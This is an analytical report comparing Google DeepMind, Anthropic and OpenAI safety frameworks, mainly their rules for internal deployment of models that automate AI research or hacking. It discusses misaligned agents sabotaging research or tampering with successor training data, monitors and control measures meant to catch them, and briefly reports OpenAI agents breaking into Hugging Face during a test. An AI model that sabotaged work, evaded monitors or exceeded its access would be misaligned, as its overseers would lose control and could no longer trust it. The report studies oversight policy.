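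Google DeepMind connected AI research to misalignment in September 2025. It had previously grouped its thresholds into misuse and deceptive alignment, but the third version of the framework gave AI research its own group. Flynn and colleagues explained that the company's earlier approach to misalignment had centred on signs of deceptive reasoning, and that it was now adding protocols for models that could accelerate AI research to a destabilising degree. The company already reviewed safety cases before external launches, and would now also review them for large-scale internal deployments of models that reached advanced research thresholds, partly because these models were likely to become part of AI development.

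Sixteen months after the forum exchange, Google DeepMind had addressed the critic's main worry, but only for research. No public evidence connects the two events. The new text also kept some of the earlier focus on misuse, since it still defined the research domain as "risks of the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress".

### Who adopted the threshold, and why

In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that six covered automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that develops coding models. METR had listed the same six in March. Meta considers automated research only because it might enhance a model's other abilities, and the South Korean company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI refer more broadly to loss of control. Only Magic still lists autonomous replication as a separate threat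 with its own threshold.

METR counted the companies that name research automation as a threat, so the six don't necessarily have rules for internal use. Amazon, for example, set its threshold at AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous models, reasoning that this could speed up the arrival of models with greater weapons or hacking abilities. A company can accept that argument and still apply its safeguards only at release.

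No developer has published a full account of why automated research, rather than hacking or replication, should be the ability that triggers duties for internal deployment. Developers have explained why automated research is dangerous, or why an early threshold for replication was a poor one, but they haven't published a comparison of the abilities, so any further explanation of the choice is inference.

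The most plausible inference is that research automation became a threshold because a research model can do damage while it works inside the company with full permission, and securing the weights does not prevent that. A self-copying model does most of its damage after it gets out, so the natural defence is to keep it in. Google DeepMind's reasons from September 2025 fit this explanation well, but Anthropic's history fits it less well, since in 2023 the company applied internal controls to every ASL-3 model.

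Ease of measurement probably helped too. By 2025 there were public benchmarks for the engineering side of AI research, such as MLE-bench and RE-Bench, and OpenAI had made measurability a condition for setting a threshold. But Anthropic already had a test for replication, with a pass mark, in 2023, so ease of measurement can't be the whole explanation.

The companies also learned from the same people. Anthropic consulted ARC Evals on its first policy, Google thanked METR for its help in 2024, and Anthropic cited conversations through the Frontier Model Forum as one reason for its choice of which abilities to prioritise. The six companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the threshold than six independent judgements would be.

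Commercial interest may also have influenced the choice of threshold. A coding agent that works alone for several hours is a valuable product, and a low threshold for autonomy would have covered it. By April 2025 OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. A threshold for automating a researcher's whole job let companies sell such agents without reaching it. All three companies had this incentive, but no public document shows that it affected the drafting.

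## Why do Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds govern only release?

Google DeepMind's concern about models that can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks is that malicious people will use them, and nearly all such people are outside the company. It therefore requires safeguards on the use of these models only before releasing them to outsiders. It thinks a model that can automate AI research could also lead to severe harm while only employees are using it, so at its research thresholds it requires safeguards before some internal uses too.

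Both rules are in version 3.1 of the company's framework, which Google published on 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that this was still the newest version on 23 September.

### The two rules

The framework has five Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which Google thinks a model could contribute to severe harm without precautions. Three concern misuse and two concern research.

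| Threshold | What the model does | When safeguards on use are due | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Before external deployment | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Before external deployment | 2+ |
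| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Before external deployment | 2+ |
| Research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Before external and high-risk internal deployment | 3 |
| Research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Before external and high-risk internal deployment | 4 |

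When a model reaches one of these levels, Google must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers security mitigations, which protect the model's weights, and deployment mitigations, which are safeguards on use such as filters, monitoring and limits on what it can access. At a misuse level, Google requires adequate deployment mitigations "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". At a research level, it requires them "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development".

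Suppose Google had built the coding agent in the earlier example, which two hundred engineers started using in April and customers received at the end of May. If the agent had reached only the biological level, Google would have had until the end of May to get its safeguards approved. At a research level, Google would have needed that approval before the engineers used the agent to launch experiments for the next model.

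In one footnote, Google attributes the difference to "differences in which deployment could lead to severe harm for those respective categories". It adds that measures against theft and tampering generally help with both kinds of risk, but doesn't explain the argument further.

The previous version, from September 2025, was less explicit. It required deployment mitigations for misuse "only for external deployment, not further development", without mentioning internal deployment in that sentence. It also introduced the conditions in both rules with "for example", which Google removed in 2026. The newer text is firmer about what Google must do at each level and what it need not do for its own staff.

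The biological and cyber levels impose one duty inside the company, which is to protect model weights. Google's security condition has no exemption for internal use or further development, so it covers a model at any of the five levels even if Google never releases it. Google needs safeguards on use only if it releases the model.

### Counting the people who could misuse a model

Google defines misuse risk as the risk that threat actors use the dangerous abilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models". Security measures address exfiltration, which means theft of the model. The remaining risk comes from people with legitimate access, and it depends on how many of them there are and how many are malicious.

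Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million outsiders and five thousand vetted employees can use the same model, and that one person in 100,000 in each group would try to build a weapon with it:

Outside: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 expected attackers

Inside: 5,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.05 expected attackers

Release therefore exposes the model to 200 times as many expected attackers as internal use does.

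The calculation assumes that employees are as likely to be malicious as anyone else. If vetting made them ten times less likely to be, the ratio would rise to 2,000. It also assumes that every attacker has the same chance of success and would do the same harm. That assumption probably favours Google's rule, since an employee may know more about the model than a customer does, or have a version that never refuses. If insiders were 200 times as likely to succeed, that would cancel out the difference in numbers.

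A much larger risk from customers doesn't make the risk from employees acceptable. An expected 0.05 attackers among five thousand employees means roughly a 5% chance that at least one would try, which is high if the result could be a pandemic. And if Google's filters stopped 99.5% of the attackers among its million customers, the expected number who got through would fall from 10 to 0.05, so the customers would pose no more risk than employees working without filters.

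So the numbers are a good reason to put most of the effort into release, but they don't show that internal use needs no further safeguards. Google bases that conclusion partly on its judgement that background checks and access restrictions already deal with insider misuse at these levels.

Google doesn't publish a calculation like this one, but it reasons similarly elsewhere in the framework. When it judges the remaining risk at a misuse level, it may consider that a small, private deployment can be much less dangerous than a public one. It may also skip the full capability assessment before giving a model to a few trusted outside testers, if the responsible reviewers accept the risk.

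Google also considers what other companies' models can do. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, an attacker gains little from access to Google's. This could justify weaker safeguards even for a public launch.

This reasoning fits biology better than hacking. A model's biological knowledge does little harm until a person uses it in a laboratory, but a model with the right tools can break into a computer itself. Google defines its cyber threshold by how much a model helps with attacks and classifies it under misuse, so internal use is exempt. A model that hacked something on its own initiative would be a misalignment problem, which Google groups with AI research in its framework.

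### Why the same count fails for a research model

The calculation assumes that each user has a small, independent chance of being malicious. Copies of a model are not independent in this way, because they all have the same weights. If a model has picked up an aim that Google did not intend, every copy may have it, and limiting access to five thousand trustworthy people would not remove it.

Misalignment can be more dangerous in internal use than in a public product, even though fewer people use the model, because employees can give it permissions that customers can't.

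In the 2025 version, Google warned that research ability might make models better at undermining human control and tempt developers to deploy them more widely. Both can happen entirely within the company. Google also warned of misuse by outsiders, but that risk alone would not justify a rule about internal deployment.

The 2026 version omits that passage, but the considerations Google lists in each rule still reflect it. For misuse, they include the scope of the deployment and the abilities of other public models. For research, Google replaces both with information about the model's "propensities", or how it tends to behave. Other public models matter for misuse because they may make Google's less useful to a terrorist, but they don't make a misaligned agent inside Google safer.

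Google still follows the older way of thinking in its detailed procedure for research models, which suggests that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large, public ones. That is reasonable if the worry is misuse, but doubtful if a small private deployment consists of forty agents with permission to change the next model's training data.

### What has to happen before staff can use the model

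Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, including the research levels, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the level, consults internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan.

If the model reaches the level, staff develop safeguards. Google suggests limiting what the model can do, monitoring it and escalating problems, auditing, and alignment training, which is meant to make the model pursue its developer's intended aims. For misuse levels, Google's suggestions include verifying users, moderating accounts and paying outsiders who find flaws. Those measures suit a product with customers, but most would do little about an agent that an engineer has authorised to work on training code.

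Google then tests the safeguards, partly through red teaming, in which people try to defeat them. It uses the results to prepare a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. For a research model, the assessment must cover both internal and external deployment. Google may consider how likely the model is to get around the safeguards, what would happen if it did, and whether the model might become more capable after the assessment.

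A model at a Critical Capability Level also needs a safety case. For example, if the assessment found that a monitor catches nearly all the sabotage attempts that testers devise, the developer would have to argue in the safety case that this is good enough, given what the model could do with the attempts that the monitor misses.

Google's reviewers have to approve the remaining risk before a high-risk internal deployment begins. They judge whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Google gives no figure for "acceptable", and it admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

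After approval, Google may revise the assessment or the safeguards if it learns of incidents or other new evidence, and any material change to the safety case goes back for review. The framework calls this later evidence "post-market monitoring", a term from product regulation, and Google doesn't explain what the term would cover for a model that hasn't been released yet.

The procedure is sensible, but Google might not start it in time. The only firm deadline for the full capability assessment is a model's first external deployment. Google also promises to assess risk "as appropriate" throughout development and to run lighter checks after later stages of training, so it may well discover a research capability earlier. But the framework doesn't require the full assessment before staff start using a model, and the internal rule applies only after an assessment finds that the model has reached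 a research-automation threshold.

A model reaches the acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result. No model can meet that definition before someone uses it for research, so the first high-risk deployment could come before the review that is supposed to precede it. The alert threshold could prevent this if Google acts on it early enough.

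Further development is exempt at every level, so Google can keep training a research model without approved safeguards on its use. The line between development and internal deployment isn't always clear when the model's job is to develop AI. If a model runs experiments on its successor, Google would presumably count that as internal deployment, because the framework lists automating AI research as an example of a high-risk use. Tests are more likely to count as development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test, and a similar test at Google might not come under this rule.

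### Stronger protection for the weights

Google takes its security levels from a framework by the research organisation RAND. Until 2026, Google recommended level 2 for all three misuse thresholds. Version 3.1 raised that to "2+", which Google defines as RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The additions may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, checks for tampering in training data, and staff who look for intruders around the clock.

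For the acceleration level, Google recommends security level 3, which may add controls that stop any one person from getting access alone. For the automation level, it recommends security level 4, which may add measures such as isolating the weights and tightening security at data centres.

Google thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon have too few resources to seriously threaten the company's security. States might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects automated defences and society's adaptation to limit the damage. It doesn't think the danger justifies stronger security that would hold back innovation.

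Research models call for higher security levels because, as described earlier, a thief with enough computing power could use one to develop still more powerful abilities. That reason doesn't depend on what happens inside Google. Strong security and safeguards on internal use address separate problems, even though the same thresholds call for both.

These levels are recommendations, and Google may judge weaker security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4. This is partly reasonable, since protecting one copy achieves little if a thief can get an equivalent elsewhere. But it also means that poor security at other companies could lower the standard at Google.

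### Which internal deployments are high-risk, and who decides?

In 2025 Google applied the internal rule to "large scale internal deployments". In 2026 it replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", though it didn't include this in its list of changes. The new wording fits misalignment better, because a single agent that can alter training runs could be more dangerous than a company-wide assistant that answers questions about holiday allowances.

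The glossary defines high-risk internal deployments as releases to employees for uses "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google doesn't specify how great the potential has to be, or how much of the research a model has to do before its use counts as automation. Most current research use is somewhere between an engineer accepting a few lines of suggested code, which probably doesn't count, and a team of agents designing and running experiments overnight, which probably does.

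The security example shows a gap in the rules. Suppose a model reaches the cyber level but neither research level, and Google uses it to build the systems that protect its own weights. The glossary defines this as a high-risk internal deployment. But the cyber level is a misuse level, so it requires no safeguards for internal deployment, even when it is high-risk. Google would have to review this use only if the model had also reached the separate, lower threshold for stealth, which has the same internal rule as the research levels.

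The framework assigns approval to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. In an update on its responsibility work, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. This may be the body the framework refers to, but a forum for launches is not an obvious place to decide whether forty engineers may give an agent new permissions. Google also does not specify who classifies a use as high-risk. If a research team classifies its own project as low-risk, the reviewers may never see it.

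*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the framework's new governance section thin. Google asserts there that responsibilities are clear and that escalation procedures exist, but the analysis objects that the section doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises the lack of detail about when Google would bring in outside experts. Overall, it still considers version 3.1 an improvement, especially because of the lower thresholds and stronger security.

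The missing details matter more for internal deployment than for a launch, because outsiders can't test a model that only employees use. Google doesn't promise to announce that such a model has reached a research-automation threshold. It aims to tell the authorities if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but Google decides whether one does.

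Even a published safety case may not reveal how Google reached a decision. Outside researchers who reviewed an earlier safety case could not tell whether Google had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5.

### Has any Gemini model reached a research level?

Google's published findings suggest that none had by mid-October 2026. According to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had not crossed the company's first autonomy threshold. The company tested this with RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering.

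Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers a much more capable model. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This implies that Argon was below both of the framework's research levels, since one requires substantially faster progress and the other requires a model that can replace a whole team. The report assesses these levels under "loss of control", separately from misuse risks, which is consistent with the reasoning behind the two rules.

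If that reading is right, the research levels have not yet required Google to prepare a safety case for internal use. The rule has been in the framework for more than a year, but how strictly Google would apply it is still unknown. The finding that some parts of research are already automated also suggests a weakness in the rule, which depends on the two higher levels. An agent that does only one part of the research may have all the access it needs to interfere with a training run.

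On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon, which replaced Argon as Google's strongest model, and singled out its abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. In early November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which links to summaries of how the company evaluated each model, listed Argon but not Carbon. The findings for Argon don't settle whether Carbon has reached a research level. The framework required Google to repeat the full assessment before releasing Carbon if it came from a new foundational training run, or if its abilities had grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

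## What does Anthropic require, and what followed when it met the threshold?

Google has apparently never had to apply its internal-deployment rule to a model, but Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold. Anthropic had rewritten its policy by then, and meeting the threshold required less of the company than a similar finding would have a year earlier.

### The affirmative case

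Until February 2026, version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to write an affirmative case for any model that crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for matching an entry-level researcher. The case had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had mitigated them.

If the model could edit the code that trains its successor, Anthropic would have had to name that as a route to harm. It would then have had to argue, for example, that a person reads every such edit and that a monitor would catch an attempt to hide one. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not support this argument.

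Version 2 also let Anthropic "deploy or store" a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that no others were needed. The rule therefore covered models that nobody was using.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. But it said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". So it did not rely on them alone, and also published the external version of a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model undermining the work it is supposed to be doing, for instance by tampering with research or with evidence about its own safety. Anthropic had promised when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write such a report for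 every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

This was a sensible way to handle a blurry threshold. It is easier to tell whether one model is clearly better than another than whether a model could do a junior researcher's entire job, and less depends on the harder question if the company writes the report either way. But the arrangement was voluntary, whereas the policy would have required the affirmative case if Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

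### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after that statement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3, which took effect on 24 February. The company has amended it several times since. According to *Anthropic RSI-Warnung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German-language commentary on the company's share offering, version 3.4 dates from 8 July and was still current on 4 November.

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. The old policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. If it paused to build safeguards and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what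 it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the day of the release, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair correction to anyone who thought the old policy was unbreakable, but a company is under more pressure when it must publicly amend a rule before breaking it than when it has only published a goal.

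The collective action argument is a much better reason for refusing to pause alone than for refusing to commit to internal safeguards. If a misaligned model inside Anthropic tampers with its successor, a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce the damage. Reviewing code more strictly or giving agents fewer permissions would slow Anthropic down, but far less than a pause would. Anthropic could answer that even modest delays add up at the current pace, and that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough.

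Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers its research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. That is closer to the old upper level, AI R&D-5, than to AI R&D-4, and version 3.4 has no threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher. The separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings now covers sabotage. For that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

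### Which unreleased models Anthropic has to report on

A Risk Report sets out what Anthropic's models can do, what safeguards they have, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Some models require a separate analysis between reports. The rules differ for models that the public can use and models that only staff can use.

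| | In the regular Risk Report | Separate analysis between reports |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | All of them | If the model is significantly more capable than every model whose biological and chemical, misalignment or research risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Models in internal use only | Only if misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report | Within 30 days of determining that misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed |

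At a minimum, the regular report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The internal row doesn't include biological or chemical risk. For example, engineers start using the coding agent in April, and customers get it at the end of May. If it is far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens, but no more dangerous as a researcher or saboteur, Anthropic doesn't have to publish anything about it until the end of May. If it is significantly more dangerous as a researcher, and Anthropic determines this on 15 April, the analysis is due by 15 May, before customers get the agent.

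Anthropic assesses the models in a Risk Report against all its main threats, so an internal model included because of its research ability should have its biological abilities examined too. Biological abilities alone are not enough to put an internal model in the report.

Anthropic does not explain this asymmetry in the rule itself, but it came close to doing so in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It said then that its biological threat models involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees able to steal one did not change the risk much. At AI R&D-4, it said, the danger generally came from "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on theft. Google's reasoning is much the same.

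The 30 days run from the day Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one. Staff could use a model internally for two months before anyone concludes that it is significantly riskier than the last. The requirement also depends on an increase in risk. If Anthropic has already published an analysis of one very dangerous internal model, an equally dangerous successor doesn't require a new analysis, even if staff use it for ten times as much work.

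By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude did none of the company's research and development with full autonomy in August 2026. If "fully autonomous" has the same meaning in the policy, none of Claude's work that month would have met the minimum case for automatically including a model in a Risk Report, and inclusion would have depended on Anthropic judging the risk significant.

Even so, Anthropic's risk reporting does seem to cover internal models. Januschewsky links the August 2026 Risk Report to an unreleased system called Model 2, which he describes as beyond Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Under a rule based only on releases, outsiders would have no reason to expect to hear about such a model before its launch.

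If Anthropic has started using a reportable model internally between two reports, it must also explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Staff and outsiders can then criticise the explanation, but by that time the model may have been in use for months. Google's rule is vague, but it requires approval before a high-risk internal deployment begins.

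### What the threshold calls for

Anthropic lists several measures for a company at the research threshold, which it plans to carry out whatever its competitors do. The most relevant to internal use is what it calls "eyes on everything". The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the published principles it trains Claude to follow. If an agent quietly dropped a set of examples from its successor's training data, the logs would record the change and a second AI system would be looking for it. Whether that system caught the change would depend on how capable it was and whether it shared the first one's aims.

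Anthropic also plans ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. Some tests examine the model's inner workings, and in others staff try to fool the company's auditing methods. Anthropic also wants its internal testers to become better at getting round its product safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. This last aim concerns customers and has little to do with agents doing research.

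Beside these plans, the policy lists recommendations for the whole industry, and they are much more demanding. A developer at the threshold should be able to make a strong argument that:

- no user or thief, even one with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model, which probably takes security at about level 4 on RAND's scale
- malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use it for that purpose either
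- the model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself

Anthropic's recommendation on employees applies at the research threshold but not at the biological thresholds, where it asks developers to consider only people who use their products or steal the weights. At the research threshold, it asks developers to take into account internal tools that are less restricted than the public versions. It expects this to require an internal usage policy that even the chief executive could not bypass. Reaching the research threshold would therefore also make it harder for an employee to get the model's help with a pathogen.

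Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it does make some promises that depend on its competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development and deployment as needed. If all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will at least match their overall level of protection, again delaying if it must. With several companies close together at the frontier, neither condition is likely to hold, because the first requires a clear lead and the second requires every competitor to be careful. Anthropic has not promised any delay in a close race against careless competitors, the situation that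 worried it enough to rewrite its policy, though it has reserved the right to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

The threshold also affects who checks the company's reasoning. Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers get a copy with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the omissions from the public version were justified. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic chooses them with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's directors and can also ask for a review at other times.

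This is stronger than anything Google promises about an internal model. But the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow the reviewer's recommendations. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors pose the same risk anyway.

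### From "imminently" to "met"

Anthropic announced in a prospectus that it had met the threshold. A prospectus is the document in which a company selling shares to the public must disclose the risks to its business. In the original version, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It then revised the passage twice in about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions for the newsletter Future Shock.

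Anthropic made the first revision in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. It now admitted that it had missed such an acceleration before. It also said that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

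Investors were also warned that the models' abilities could outgrow the company's safety measures, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Januschewsky reports another passage, which got less attention, in which Anthropic said it did not expect to let Claude develop whole generations of frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, and was considering policy changes to keep people in control.

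Januschewsky considers the admission about the past more important than the word "imminently". A safety policy with thresholds assumes that the company can see a threshold coming, but a company that measures acceleration after the fact will learn of the threshold only once it has crossed it. This is a good criticism, and it applies most strongly to internal use. A company can delay a launch while it waits for better data, but by the time it has data on internal acceleration, the models that caused it have already done the work.

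On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment. As Zinner quotes it, the company had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic also removed the sentence about not having designated any current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the amendment concerned the direction of the company's research.

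Basing the determination on expectations is cautious, because benchmarks lag behind research and a company that waits for them will always be late. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold as early as mid-July. But outsiders can't check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't identify those future models in the filing, or give a size or a date for the acceleration it expects. METR has listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions.

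Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and would issue more reports. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, it had said it would soon publish more about overall trends in acceleration. None of these steps limits what a model may do inside the company.

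### The criticism

On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, publicised an open statement against Anthropic (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, and Nobel Prize and Fields Medal winners. They called for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and for people to reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance".

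The Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that Anthropic should stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and press for laws that would make its competitors stop too. The Institute still quoted the wording of 2 November, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the definition, and did not use the stronger statement that Anthropic had filed eight days before the criticism. Since even a critic did not use it, the statement had probably appeared with little publicity.

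The charge of inconsistency has some support. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay of 12 September to slow the pace at which it improves its models. METR was then in the middle of the assessment that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about the industry, concludes that automating AI research is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On his reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

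Anthropic argues in its policy against stopping alone, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Aguirre's proposal partly answers this objection, because he wants a law that binds everyone, and Anthropic also says that third parties should govern all frontier developers. He and Anthropic disagree about what the company should do until such a law exists. The argument against stopping alone is weaker for a company near the front than for one in the middle, because a leader that slows down also slows the rivals who learn from it or race to match it, though how much is unknown.

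The Institute also says that the 2026 rewrite abandoned promises to pause unsafe development and removed important tripwires for self-improvement. The first claim is largely right, though Anthropic kept its conditional promises to delay. On the second, the Institute has a point about AI R&D-4, the level that Opus 4.6 was approaching when Anthropic rewrote the policy. But the policy still includes a research threshold, and Anthropic has now reported meeting it, which somewhat harmed its image during a share offering.

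### Disclosure more than restraint

Based on the public evidence from November, meeting the threshold changed what Anthropic had to disclose much more than how it could use its models. In 2025, Anthropic would have had to secure the weights of a model at AI R&D-5 against theft by a state. The November determination might not have triggered that rule, because the definitions differ in detail and Anthropic would have judged the model rather than its own overall pace. But the new policy has no such requirement for Anthropic, and security at that level is now a recommendation to the industry.

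Anthropic also began most of its own planned measures before it met the threshold. It had launched the security research projects by April 2026, and the monitor that screens its internal agents was already running in August. In a footnote to its list of planned measures, Anthropic says the list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. It is reassuring that the company did not wait to start monitoring, but the early start makes the monitoring poor evidence of the threshold's effect. If Anthropic achieves its goal of "Eyes on everything", daily work could change a good deal, since every important step in building a model would leave a record that people and machines search. The company publishes such goals in a safety roadmap and grades its own progress on them, but does not make them hard commitments.

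Disclosure can still restrain a company indirectly. Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to the description or report the change. At least 200 employees get the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Knowing that colleagues, and possibly an outside reviewer, would read the justification could deter an executive from giving agents more freedom over training runs, but the executive could still go ahead.

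The next Risk Report is due by the end of February 2027, within six months of the August report. In it, Anthropic has to discuss which thresholds it believes it has crossed and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends to everyone else. It may also have to settle whether the report requires external review. That review is compulsory for reports that cover a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic met the threshold based on models it has yet to build, while judging that Mythos 5.2 falls short. Read literally, the policy could let the company pass its research threshold without having any model that requires the review.

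## Why does OpenAI attach its internal-deployment duty to cyber capability?

OpenAI worries that a model good at hacking could break out of the restrictions the company relies on to manage every other danger. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use by its own staff when a model reaches the lower of its two cyber thresholds. At the equivalent threshold for AI research, OpenAI only has to secure the model's weights. Google does nearly the reverse, exempting internal use at its cyber level and covering it at its research levels.

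### The duties in version 2

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Ability | High: before release | High: inside the company | Critical |
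|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Nothing beyond security controls | Security controls | The same |

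A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is High for self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI agrees with Google on biology but not on hacking. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example reached only a cyber threshold. Google could let its two hundred engineers use the agent in April with no safeguards beyond security. OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment by then if two hundred engineers count as "large-scale", a term for which its framework gives no number.

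When a model reaches the Critical threshold in any kind of capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development. These safeguards have to work against malicious employees and misaligned models as well as outside attackers.

To meet the misalignment duty at High, OpenAI has to support one or more of five claims:

- the model can't carry out harmful tasks by itself
- its values hold up in unfamiliar situations
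- it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm
- people and monitors would catch it in time
- it lacks the permissions or connections to do damage

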